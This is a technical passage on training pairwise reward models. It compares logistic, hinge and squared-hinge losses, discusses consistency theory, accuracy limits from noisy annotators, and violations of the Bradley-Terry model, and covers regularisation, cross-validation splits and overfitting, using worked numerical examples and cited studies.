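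The losses differ in how they treat the contradictory third pair. Under the hinge loss, this pair pushes w down with a force of 0.5 × C, however wrong the model is about it. At w = 1 the other two pairs have the lead they need, so raising w further would only increase the loss on the third pair, and w stays at 1 for every C from 2 upwards. The multipliers from the kernel formula give the same result. At C = 4 they are 0, 3 and 4, so w = 0×2 + 3×1 + 4×(−0.5) = 1. The contradictory pair's multiplier is at the cap, while the first pair, which has the largest difference, has no influence on the result.

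Under the logistic loss, all three pairs contribute to the gradient at every value of w. The model gives the third judgment a probability of 43% at C = 1 and 38% at C = 4, so weaker regularisation makes the model treat that judgment as less likely. As C grows further, w rises towards a limit of about 1.35, where the gradients from the two agreeing pairs exactly balance the gradient from the contradictory one. Without the third pair, w would have no limit because the logistic loss would keep falling as w grew, just as an item that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite strength. Only the penalty would keep w finite. The hinge loss on the two agreeing pairs is zero for any w of 1 or more.

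Squaring the hinge loss gives the contradictory pair more influence on the weight, because its gradient then grows with the size of the error. The same calculation gives w = 0.43 at C = 1 and 0.47 at C = 4, so quadrupling C barely changes the weight.

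## What theory says about the choice of loss and the limit on accuracy

No reward model can predict human choices perfectly, because people sometimes choose the worse of two items. This limits accuracy whatever the loss, and the limit is lowest when the two items are close in quality.

### The limit set by noisy judgments

If annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the best prediction for any pair is that the annotator will prefer the item with the higher true score. When that item leads by d, this prediction is right with probability σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), so no model can have a higher expected accuracy on new single judgments of such pairs. The limit is about 95% at d = 3, about 62% at d = 0.5, and 79% for a test set with equal numbers of both. Labelling each pair by the majority of several judgments raises the limit. At d = 0.5, the majority of three independent annotators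 favours the higher-scoring item 68% of the time, and the majority of five 72% of the time.

Label noise also makes differences between models harder to detect. Suppose one model puts every pair in its true order and another does so for only 80% of pairs. On pairs with d = 3, their expected accuracies are 95% and 77%. On pairs with d = 0.5, they are 62% and 57%. The 20-point difference in correct ordering has shrunk to a 5-point difference in expected accuracy, roughly the margin of error in a test of 400 pairs. Similar accuracies on pairs with small d are therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

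Across a whole dataset, the limit depends on how much the items differ. Sun and colleagues assume that the true scores of a language model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution, and that an annotator labels a pair correctly with probability σ(k × lead), where k is the annotator's skill. An annotator with k = 0 therefore guesses, and one with a very large k is almost always right. They report that the expected share of correct labels is 67.5%, 72.5%, 77.8% and 84.3% when k² times the score variance is 1, 2, 4 and 10, respectively.

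Those percentages are correct if "variance" means the variance of the difference between two scores. Their formula uses the variance of a single score, which is half as large, so the correct percentages are higher.

| k² × variance | Share correct, using the variance of the difference | Share correct, using the variance of one score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 82.8% |
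| 10 | 84.3% | 88.3% |

Each percentage is also a limit on accuracy, because a model with the true scores agrees with the annotator exactly when the label is correct. An accuracy of 75% is close to the best possible on a dataset with a limit of 77.8%, but about 9 points below the limit on one where it is 84.3%. Accuracies from different datasets are therefore weak evidence of which model is better unless the limits are known. Sun and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, comparing answers to different prompts raises the expected share of correct labels, because the scores are further apart. A model tested on such pairs could therefore have a higher accuracy without being better.

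Repeated judgments give a rough estimate of the limit on accuracy. If a person prefers one answer with probability p each time, they make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of their "much better" judgments, which implies a p, and therefore a limit, of about 85%. The reward model's 72.8% accuracy on such judgments should be compared with 85%, not 100%. For "slightly better" judgments, the same calculation gives a limit of 71%. Both estimates are imprecise because few judgments were repeated.

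### Whether minimising the loss gives the best order

Accuracy is hard to maximise directly because it jumps when two scores cross and is flat everywhere else. Each of the three methods instead minimises a loss that is easier to work with. A loss is consistent if, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scoring function, minimising it also minimises the share of pairs in the wrong order.

For a single pair, both losses lead to the right order. If 70% of people prefer A to B, the logistic loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If only 51% prefer A, that margin falls to 0.04. The hinge loss is lowest at a margin of 1 in both cases.

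The hinge loss can fail with three items because the leads between them can't all equal 1. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, so the fit has to compromise. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012) uses such a case to prove that the hinge loss is inconsistent with AUC. In the paper's setting, people label each item good or bad, and AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. AUC equals pairwise accuracy when every pair contains one good and one bad item.

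Three items that people call good 40%, 45% and 60% of the time satisfy the conditions of their proof. The expected hinge loss is lowest when the scores are 0, 0 and 1, so the first two items tie. The logistic loss gives scores of 0, 0.20 and 0.81, which rank all three items correctly. The hinge loss fails to order the closest pair, in which the better item wins only 55% of the time. If the tie counts as half right, the hinge loss has an overall accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 63.2% for the logistic loss.

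Gao and Zhou prove that a convex loss is consistent with AUC if it is smooth, never rises as the lead grows and slopes downwards at a lead of zero. The logistic loss, the squared hinge loss and a hinge loss with a slightly rounded corner all qualify. The ordinary hinge loss has a sharp corner at a lead of 1, which can make it inconsistent when labels are noisy. It is consistent when there is no noise, meaning that every item is always good or always bad.

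In *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2012) extended their 2010 results and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In their setting, people compare items directly, and each preference can carry a weight. Finding the order that disagrees least with the weighted preferences is NP-hard, so probably no fast method always finds it. Because computers can minimise convex losses quickly, no convex loss, including the logistic and hinge losses, can be consistent in general unless P = NP. They also prove that convex pairwise losses can fail in "low-noise" cases, where the best order is easy to find.

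The following results are such a case.

| Pair | Comparisons | Wins for the first item |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 6 |
| B and C | 10 | 9 |
| A and C | 100 | 55 |

The order A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair. But a Bradley-Terry model with one free score per item gives A 0.29, B 0.77 and C 0. It ranks B first because B's strong record against C outweighs its narrow defeat by A. The hinge loss without a penalty gives A and B the same score. More data in the same proportions would not change either result.

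The two papers are consistent because the Bradley-Terry model holds in only one of their settings. In the table, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, A would then beat C 93% of the time, but in the table it does so only 55% of the time. In Gao and Zhou's setting, the win rates always follow Bradley-Terry, with each item's score equal to the log-odds that people call it good. The theory therefore guarantees the logistic loss an advantage over the hinge loss only when Bradley-Terry holds.

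Duchi and colleagues recommend combining many people's partial judgments of the same items into one set of scores before fitting a model. This is not possible for a typical reward modelling dataset, where each answer appears in only one comparison. They also show that making the margin depend on the strength of the preference does not restore consistency.

#### Why the difference may not show in practice

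Consistency assumes unlimited data and unrestricted scoring functions. A developer with a few thousand noisy comparisons and limited features has larger sources of error than the 1.7 points lost in the three-item example. A test of 1,000 pairs measures an accuracy near 63% only to within about 3 points. *A Univariate Bound of Area Under ROC (2018)* notes that support vector machines trained with the hinge loss often achieve a good AUC, which consistency theory cannot explain.

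The guarantee for the logistic loss is also loose. Gao and Zhou show that the shortfall in AUC is at most twice the square root of the excess loss. For a model whose loss is within 0.01 of the minimum, the bound allows an AUC up to 0.2 below the best.

Mohri and Zhong (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the standard losses give no useful guarantee for neural networks. Networks are continuous functions, so they give nearly equal scores to nearly identical answers. Suppose people always prefer one of two such answers, but no available network can score it more than 0.01 above the other. A network that scores both answers equally has a logistic loss of 0.693, and the best network has a loss of 0.688. The losses are almost equal, although only the second network orders the pair correctly.

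This is a worst case in which the data contain only pairs of nearly identical answers and people agree unanimously on which is better. An ordinary dataset would probably contain few pairs this similar, with judgments close to evenly split, so misranking them would reduce accuracy only slightly. Mohri and Zhong propose adding a margin by replacing d with d − γ in the loss, with a larger γ for answers that differ more in meaning. But their guarantee for a loss with a margin includes an extra term for margins the model cannot reach. For the pair above, that term is about 0.99 when γ = 1, so the guarantee again ensures almost nothing. Using a smaller margin for similar answers also assumes that similar wording means similar quality, which is false when a single wrong digit ruins an answer.

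### When only the order matters

A developer who uses a reward model only to pick the best of several answers needs only the right order, so cubing every score would not change the choices. Sun and colleagues call this requirement order consistency and conclude that calibrated probabilities are optional. By this standard, Bradley-Terry is one acceptable method among several, and the lack of a probability model is no objection to Ranking SVM. As an alternative, they propose an ordinary classifier that predicts from an answer alone whether it won its comparison, which they tested against Bradley-Terry in more than 12,000 runs.

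The theory assumes that annotators are right more than half the time on every pair. The scoring function that agrees with them most often therefore follows the true order, so a model can learn that order from noisy labels. Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that agrees with annotators often enough must usually agree with the true order. However, their bound guarantees better agreement than guessing only if the model matches more than 98% of the annotators' choices. The first argument is more useful because that threshold is far above the accuracy limits in their Gaussian example.

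They have a stronger result for Bradley-Terry reward models that use a neural network. As comparisons accumulate, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones, and the differences between scores approach the true differences for most items. The proof assumes that

- choices follow Bradley-Terry;
- the true score is a smooth function of the answer's embedding;
- few pairs have a nearly certain outcome;
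- the network has a suitable size, and training gets close to the lowest possible loss.

The result shows that a model can learn from answers that each appear in only one comparison. But for long embeddings, the error bound shrinks extremely slowly as data grows. If the score function has two derivatives and the theorem's most favourable assumption about nearly certain outcomes holds, then, ignoring logarithms, halving the bound takes about 11 times as much data for an embedding of 10 numbers and 2²⁵¹ times as much for one of 1,000. Real reward models evidently learn faster than this, so the theorem does not explain why they work as well as they do.

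The bound on the error in a score difference also contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is roughly the probability that the better item wins. This factor is about 4 when p is 62% and 21 when p is 95%. Pairs with a large difference in reward therefore show clearly which item is better but give a poor estimate of how much better it is, so Sun and colleagues suggest comparing items that are fairly close in reward. This conflicts with their argument for comparing answers to different prompts, which is that annotators label more pairs correctly when the differences are larger.

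#### When the size of the lead matters

Reinforcement learning can produce different behaviour from two reward models that order every pair of answers identically, because it maximises the average reward, which depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Suppose chatbot X's answers always score 1, while half of chatbot Y's answers score 0 and half score 3. Y has the higher average, 1.5 against 1. Taking the square root of every score keeps all the answers in the same order, but Y's average falls to 0.87 while X's stays at 1, so X now has the higher average.

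The same is true when a developer trades reward against a penalty. In language model training, the usual penalty discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength τ, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(score/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two answers were equally likely and τ = 1, a score lead of 0.5 raises the better answer's probability to 62%, while a lead of 5 raises it to 99%. Changing τ can correct for scores that are all too large by the same factor, but not for scores that exaggerate small differences more than large ones. The hinge loss can cause this distortion because, for a single pair, the lead that minimises it is 1 whether the better answer wins 51% or 99% of comparisons.

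The argument for order consistency therefore holds for picking the best answer, but not for reinforcement learning. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) cites recent findings that high-variance rewards are more effective for training language models. This is another reason not to judge a reward model only by how it ranks answers.

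### When Bradley-Terry is false

Any model that gives each item a single score rules out some patterns of preference. Under Bradley-Terry, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A's win rate against C must be at least the larger of those two rates. Fang and colleagues call this strong stochastic transitivity and note how much it restricts the model. Ten items form 45 pairs, each with a potentially different win rate, but Bradley-Terry has only nine free parameters.

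#### Cycles and disagreement

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Any set of scores puts at least one of the three pairs in the wrong order, so the best possible accuracy is 57% if the pairs are equally common, compared with 70% for a model that could treat each pair separately. A larger network does not help if it still scores one item at a time. According to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity (2026)*, models that take two answers together can represent cycles, but the computation needed for ranking grows with the square of the number of candidates. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, while a reward model needs only 16 scores.

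*From RLHF to Direct Alignment (2026)* explains that cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. They can also appear when each annotator is consistent. If one third of annotators rank the items A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then a two-thirds majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and another prefers C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences (2026)* suggests that cycles in language models' choices have the same explanation, as a model may switch between several coherent orderings.

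Comparison data may not show whether annotators disagree with one another or are each inconsistent. If 60% of people always prefer the shorter of two answers and 40% always prefer the longer one, single judgments from random annotators look the same as if everyone preferred the shorter answer 60% of the time. In the first case, a model given the annotator's identity could be right every time, but in the second, no model could exceed 60% accuracy. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify different types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers. In this example, asking the same people several times would also distinguish the two cases.

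#### Noise that is not logistic

The logistic curve is an assumption about annotators' errors. Sun and colleagues derive it by supposing that each annotator judges an answer's true score with some personal bias, and that the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. A normal distribution gives Thurstone's model instead. Both models rank any single pair the same way, since the better item wins more than half the time in both, but they infer different score gaps from the same win rate. If the difference in biases follows a standard normal distribution, true gaps of 1 and 3 produce win rates of 84.1% and 99.9%. Bradley-Terry fits those rates with gaps of 1.7 and 6.6, so a gap that is really three times as large looks four times as large. This distortion matters most for pairs in which one answer is much better and for uses that depend on the size of rewards.

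#### What the fit recovers

Pukdee and colleagues show that when no set of scores can reproduce the true win rates, a Bradley-Terry fit finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to them. The distance is the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged over all pairs with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result holds because the expected logistic loss equals this average plus a constant.

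As a result, the choice of pairs can change the ranking. In the earlier example with 100 comparisons of A and C, the model ranked B above A. If the win rates stay the same but the data contain 100 comparisons of A and B and 10 of each other pair, the model ranks A first. When the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, the mix of pairs affects only how precisely the model estimates the scores.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two sets of win rates, chosen to have the same best-fitting scores. One set followed Bradley-Terry and the other did not. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the estimated scores got closer to the best-fitting ones in both cases, with the typical error falling from about 0.25 to below 0.1. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed Bradley-Terry, but only to 6.6 points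 for the other.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that Bradley-Terry holds exactly if, for a given prompt, the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two separate sources, such as a good generator and a bad one. The true score of an answer is then the logarithm of how much more likely it is to appear as the preferred answer than as the rejected one. A dataset in which people write the preferred answer by editing the rejected one violates this condition, and they warn that the model may not fit such data.

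#### Small leads and missing comparisons

Even when the Bradley-Terry model holds, learning to order pairs with close scores takes more data. A learned model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap between the two scores is smaller than the true gap. Pukdee and colleagues use this to show that accuracy is at least the share of test pairs with a true gap of k or more, minus an error term proportional to 1/k². Halving k to include closer pairs makes the error term four times as large.

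One experiment kept the order of 16 artificial items but spaced their scores evenly, which widened the smallest gaps. Accuracy improved, especially with little data and on the pairs that had been closest, and the improvement shrank as the data grew. This supports the theory, but spacing the scores evenly also made the simulated choices less noisy, and it cannot improve a dataset whose true scores are fixed.

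The error term also depends on connectivity, their term for how well the training comparisons distinguish between scoring functions that would rank the test items differently. To see its effect on real data, they trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions and answers.

| Training data | Average lead | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
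|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets concentrate on safety and have low connectivity to the test pairs. SHP has the smallest leads but the highest connectivity, and it gave higher accuracy than both. There are only four datasets, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. The test labels came from another reward model, so the σ(d) limit does not apply and noisy test judgments cannot explain any of the errors. All four models used the same loss, yet their accuracies differ by 8 points, about five times the difference between the logistic and hinge losses in the three-item example.

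## How regularisation and capacity are tuned

Two reward models fitted with the same loss to the same comparisons can differ in accuracy because each method leaves the developer some settings to choose. The main ones are the strength of the regularisation penalty and the model's capacity, which is the range of scoring functions it can represent. Developers usually fit several versions and keep the one that does best on comparisons they left out of the fitting. If they choose those comparisons badly, they can end up keeping a model that predicts poorly on new items.

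### Why a penalty can be necessary

Suppose A has beaten B in all three of their comparisons, and neither has been compared with any other item. The total logistic loss is 3·log(1 + exp(−g)), where g is A's score minus B's. The loss keeps falling as g grows, so the best-fitting g is infinite and the model gives B no chance of winning. Three wins are weak evidence for that, because if the two items were equally good, one of them would win all three comparisons a quarter of the time.

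A penalty of (λ/2) × (sum of squared scores) makes the answer finite. For a given lead, the penalty is smallest when the two scores are g/2 and −g/2, where it equals λg²/4. The total is lowest when

λg/2 = 3/(1 + exp(g)).

| λ | A's lead | Predicted chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 56% |
| 1 | 1.29 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 2.96 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 4.82 | 99% |
| 0 | infinite | 100% |

Thirty wins out of thirty with λ = 1 also give a lead of 2.96, because the lead here depends only on the ratio of λ to the number of comparisons. A published λ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the dataset and whether the loss was summed or averaged over it.

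The example fails Ford's condition for finite scores because B has never beaten A. Any item or group of items that has never lost to the rest breaks the condition. Fang and colleagues note that a squared penalty guarantees a unique finite solution whatever the results.

Scores computed from features also become infinite if some set of weights puts every training pair in the right order. This is almost certain when there are more features than pairs. For example, a model that scores answers with a weighted sum of 4,096 embedding values can nearly always order 4,000 training pairs perfectly, even if the labels are random. A weighted sum has low capacity only when the pairs clearly outnumber the features.

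The penalty can also be read as a prior, a belief about the scores before any comparisons are seen. The penalised fit gives the most probable scores if each one was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. With λ = 1, the lead between two random items has a standard deviation of 1.4, and an item with that lead wins 80% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 4.5, and an item with that lead wins 99% of the time. Newman's imaginary comparisons, which give every item one win and one loss against an average item, are a different prior. In the three-wins example they give a lead of 1.81 and a probability of 86%.

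Shrinking the scores can also change their order when some items have far fewer comparisons than others. Suppose X and Y have each been compared only with a third item, whose score is fixed at 0. X won 3 of its 3 comparisons, and Y won 90 of its 100.

| λ | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 2.43 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.99 |

X ranks first with weak regularisation, but Y overtakes it when regularisation is strong. The right order depends on how much items of this kind really vary, which is a good reason to choose λ from data.

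The same penalty is used today where comparisons are few. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a coding model attempt each task eight times and then judge pairs of its own failed attempts, weighting each preference 1, 2 or 3 by its strength. They fit a penalised Bradley-Terry model to these judgments and turn the scores into small bonuses for training. If only two attempts failed and the model strongly prefers one, the fit is the same as in the three-wins example. They then rescale each task's scores to a standard spread, so with two failed attempts λ has no effect on the bonus. The penalty is still needed because the fit would not converge without it.

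### Choosing C and the kernel

In Ranking SVM the corresponding setting is C, which equals 1/λ. With a small C, many training pairs can have a lead below 1. Raising C penalises those pairs more heavily, so the model fits the training data more closely, including any mislabelled pairs.

A Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ × squared distance), adds a second setting, γ, which controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. At a distance of 1 the similarity is 0.90 when γ = 0.1, but only 0.00005 when γ = 10. If γ is very large, each item resembles only itself. Each training item's score can then be set independently and the penalty is the sum of squared scores, so the model becomes the one-score-per-item ranking of the three-wins example, with a hinge loss. It memorises the training items and gives every new item a score of 0. If γ is very small, and C is raised to compensate, the score behaves like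 a weighted sum of features.

Blondel, Onogi and colleagues (2015), in *A Ranking Approach to Genomic Selection*, tuned the regularisation strength λ and the kernel width together. They used a kernel Ranking SVM with the squared hinge loss to rank plant lines by traits such as grain yield. Their six datasets had between 264 and 599 lines, and in five of them each line had more than 1,000 genetic markers as features, so overfitting was a serious risk. They tried 15 values of λ with each of 10 kernel widths, giving 150 combinations. The λ values were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and multiplied by the number of pairs.

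1. Set aside 20% of the plant lines for testing.
2. Split the other 80% into five parts, or folds. Fit each combination on four folds, measure its ranking quality on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has had its turn.
3. Choose the combination with the best average, and measure its quality on the lines set aside at the start.
4. Repeat everything with ten different random splits and average the results.

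The separate test set is needed because the winning combination's validation accuracy is partly luck. With 500 validation pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 2 points. If 150 combinations were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would appear about 5 points better than it was. In practice the exaggeration is smaller, because every combination is scored on the same pairs and their errors are therefore correlated.

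Ranking SVM did well over a wider range of settings than kernel regression, which predicts the trait itself, but this advantage mostly disappeared once both were tuned. Converted to pairwise accuracy, the results were 65.9% for Ranking SVM and 63.9% for regression on maize, but 66.5% and 68.0% on the larger wheat dataset. Regression did at least as well on five of the six datasets. However, it could use the exact measured trait values, whereas a reward model learned from pairwise comparisons has no such values to use.

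Blondel and colleagues also chose settings separately for each measure they reported, and their results suggest this was sensible. Sorting the methods by a measure equivalent to pairwise accuracy and by the quality of the single top-ranked plant gave orders that correlated at only 0.56. A developer who will use a reward model to pick the best of many answers should therefore tune it on that task.

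The mix of coarse and fine-grained pairs matters in a similar way. Changing the penalty tends to reorder items with close scores and leave widely separated ones alone. If fine-grained pairs make up a tenth of the validation set and a change fixes 10% of them, overall accuracy rises by only one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from noise. When fine-grained pairs are important, it helps to measure accuracy on them separately when choosing λ or C.

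### Splitting by item

In the plant study, the researchers split the plant lines between training and test sets, so no plant in a test pair had appeared in training. Splitting the pairs at random instead can give a badly wrong answer when items appear in several comparisons.

Suppose annotators judge all 4,950 possible pairs of 100 images, and the image features are pure noise. If a developer holds out a random fifth of the pairs, each image in a held-out pair still appears in about 79 training pairs. A model with a very narrow kernel learns a separate score for every image and uses those scores to order the held-out pairs, with close to 100% accuracy if the annotators are consistent. Cross-validation would choose this model over any smoother one, even though no model can do better than 50% on new images.

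Holding out 20 of the images instead gives the correct figure of about 50%, but leaves almost a third of the pairs unused. The other 80 images form 3,160 training pairs and the 20 held-out images form 190 test pairs. The remaining 1,600 pairs combine a training image with a held-out one, so they belong to neither set.

Answers in a reward modelling dataset usually appear in only one comparison, so dividing the pairs also divides the answers. But answers to the same prompt share a subject and often whole phrases, so dividing by prompt is stricter. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) chose its learning rate on 512 comparisons from 64 prompts that appeared in neither the training set nor the test set. For a search engine, the division is by query. If the model must predict the choices of new people, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the division is by person.

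### Hidden units, early stopping and frozen layers

In RankNet, capacity depends first on the number of hidden units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the features and applies a nonlinear function to it, and the score is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. With the 46 features in the search data that Chen and colleagues used, a linear scorer has 46 weights, while a network with ten hidden units has 480. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, serves the same purpose as the squared penalty. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each step, so the network can't rely on any small group of them.

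Early stopping regularises without a penalty. In the three-wins example, suppose both scores start at 0 and gradient descent uses a step size of 0.1. After 6 steps A leads by 1.28, almost the same as in the penalised fit with λ = 1. After 34 steps it leads by 2.95, close to the fit with λ = 0.1. Stopping sooner acts like a stronger penalty, so a single training run produces fits similar to those from a range of penalty strengths.

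*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), which fits reward models for a racing game and simulated robots, monitors accuracy, loss and a measure of how well the model's ranking agrees with a person's. Training ends after 50 epochs (passes through the data) without improvement, and the researchers keep the best version. They also restrict each weight in their linear models to a fixed range, 0 to 15 for the racing game and −200 to 200 for a simulated moon landing. Both ranges rule out infinite weights, and the racing game's range also builds in the assumption that no feature can lower the reward.

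Souri and colleagues fine-tuned a 16-layer image network with the RankNet loss and fixed the number of epochs in advance. They used 40 epochs for face photographs with 500 training pairs per attribute, 25 for shoes with about 1,500 to 1,800, and 2 for each of two datasets with very large numbers of pairs. The number of epochs is evidently a poor measure of training length, since 40 epochs on the face data amount to only 20,000 training pairs per attribute, counting repeats. Weight decay was 0.00001 throughout.

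Their face experiment is a useful test of capacity, because 500 pairs seem far too few to adjust a network with more than 100 million weights. They compared the fine-tuned network with a Ranking SVM that used the same network's original, frozen features. Mean accuracy was higher with the fine-tuned features, at 82.2% against 68.0% on faces and 97.8% against 94.9% on outdoor scenes, which had far more pairs. The loss and the features changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, but a gain of 14 points is much larger than one would expect from swapping the hinge loss for the logistic. The frozen features probably did worse because the network was trained to name objects, which rarely requires details such as whether someone's mouth is open. The small dataset made the result less stable, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.1 points in mean accuracy on faces,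 compared with 0.1 on the scenes. Yu and Grauman tried to capture fine detail by fitting a separate simple ranker for each new pair, instead of one model with greater capacity.

Freezing some layers is a compromise. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) used an automatic search to choose the number of layers to freeze in a small language model, the learning rate and the wording of the instruction.

| Training data | Layers frozen, larger model | Layers frozen, smaller model |
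|---|---|---|
| Chat | 26 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 12 | 17 |
| Safety | 7 | 12 |

Of the kinds of data in the table, chat needed the most frozen layers in the larger model and the fewest in the smaller one. If the best number depended mainly on the kind of data, the two columns would agree more closely. More probably, many numbers work about equally well, or the best one depends on the other settings in the search, so the table doesn't give a general rule for choosing it.

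### Smoothing the targets

Talebi, Amid and colleagues (2020), in *Rank-Smoothed Pairwise Learning in Perceptual Quality Assessment*, change the labels, whereas the methods so far restrain the model. They asked people which of two photographs was sharper and better exposed, and collected 17 million answers to nearly 3 million questions about a quarter of a million photographs. At least five people answered each question. The answers split 5–0 on 51% of pairs, 4–1 on 26% and 3–2 on 23%.

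RankNet would normally use the share of votes as its target, but five votes are a rough measure. If 60% of all people would prefer the first photograph, a panel of five still favours the second 32% of the time. The other comparisons contain more information about the pair, since each photograph also met 23 others. To use it, the researchers first estimated one strength for every photograph from all the votes with an algorithm called Rank Centrality. It imagines someone wandering from photograph to photograph, moving more often towards the one that people preferred, and takes the share of time spent at each as its strength. The strengths give a Bradley-Terry probability for every pair, and the new target is

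α × (share of votes) + (1 − α) × (probability from the global ranking).

The following illustration uses α = 0.5 and invented global probabilities.

| Votes | Share of votes | Global probability | New target | Best lead, old target | Best lead, new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | infinite | 2.20 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.41 | −0.20 |

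Smoothing makes the best lead finite for unanimous pairs, which are half of the dataset. It can also reverse the result of a close vote, as in the last row, but not of a unanimous one when α = 0.5. It therefore most affects which item is preferred in fine-grained pairs, where a few votes are least reliable.

A second setting, β, is the power to which the strengths are raised before the probabilities are computed, and values below 1 pull the probabilities towards 50%. The best accuracy came with α near 0.5 and β = 0.95. Relying on the global ranking alone gave the lowest accuracy, and giving even a little weight to the votes improved it. In simulations with 500 items, the best α was larger with more votes per pair, which make the vote share more reliable, and smaller when more of the possible pairs were compared, which improves the global ranking.

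The test on real photographs may overstate the benefit of smoothing, however. Talebi and colleagues trained on 95% of the dataset and tested on the remaining pairs. If they chose those pairs at random, nearly every photograph in the test had also appeared in about 22 training pairs. Smoothing gives the network better estimates of those photographs, so part of the gain might not carry over to new ones. The network's scores correlated at 0.71 with human ratings on a separate set of photographs, but that figure alone doesn't show that smoothing helped. The method in its original form is of little use for language reward models. When each answer appears in a single comparison, the other comparisons provide no information about it, and there is no global ranking to use for smoothing.

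### Overfitting in reward models

Christiano and colleagues had to tune their penalty during training, because new human judgments kept arriving while the robot or game player was learning. They set aside about 37% of the judgments (a fraction 1/e) for validation and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on these judgments 10% to 50% above the training loss. If the training loss was 0.40, for example, the validation loss had to lie between 0.44 and 0.60. A larger gap is a sign of overfitting, which a stronger penalty would reduce, while a very small gap suggests that the model could fit more closely with a weaker penalty. The rule is easy to automate but doesn't find the best penalty. A model with a training loss of 0.30 and a validation loss of 0.45 satisfies it, and so does one with 0.40 and 0.44, although the second is slightly better on new data. Christiano and colleagues also used dropout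 in some tasks and averaged several reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the judgments.

As another safeguard, they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05 and cannot exceed 95%. This changes how much a pair shifts the scores when the model's prediction contradicts the label.

| Lead of the preferred item | Push, logistic loss | Push, allowing 10% random answers | Push, hinge loss |
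|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 1 |
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.0008 | 1 |

With the adjustment, a label that contradicts a lead of 10 is treated as a careless error and has almost no effect on the fit. Close pairs are hardly affected. The adjustment doesn't replace the penalty. In the three-wins example the best lead would still be infinite, because the predicted probability keeps rising towards 95% as the lead grows but never reaches it.

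According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developers of OpenAI's language model InstructGPT (2022) asked people to rank between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted. With nine answers, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so a single pass through the shuffled data could use it in eight separate updates. They then put all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses, so that each answer contributes to only one update per pass and a prompt with 36 pairs counts no more than one with 6. Grouping the pairs also saves computation, as it does in RankNet, which groups the pairs that share a page.

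#### One pass through the data

According to the textbook, the most common practice today is to train for one epoch, again to avoid overfitting. Earlier models trained for much longer. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward model for 200 epochs before the game-playing agent began to learn, and Talebi and colleagues used 10.

During the first epoch every comparison is new, so the loss on each batch, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen data. From the second epoch onwards, a model with billions of weights can lower its loss by memorising which answer won. If annotators choose the better answer 75% of the time, a model that memorises every label also learns the 25% that are wrong.

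*RLBFF* (2025) trained its Bradley-Terry reward models for one epoch because such models are known to overfit beyond that. It trained reward models that write out their judgment as text for three epochs. For a fair comparison, it also limited other reward models that output a single number to one epoch. However, the one-epoch rule comes from experience with the logistic loss. A different loss might do better with two epochs, in which case the restriction would favour Bradley-Terry.

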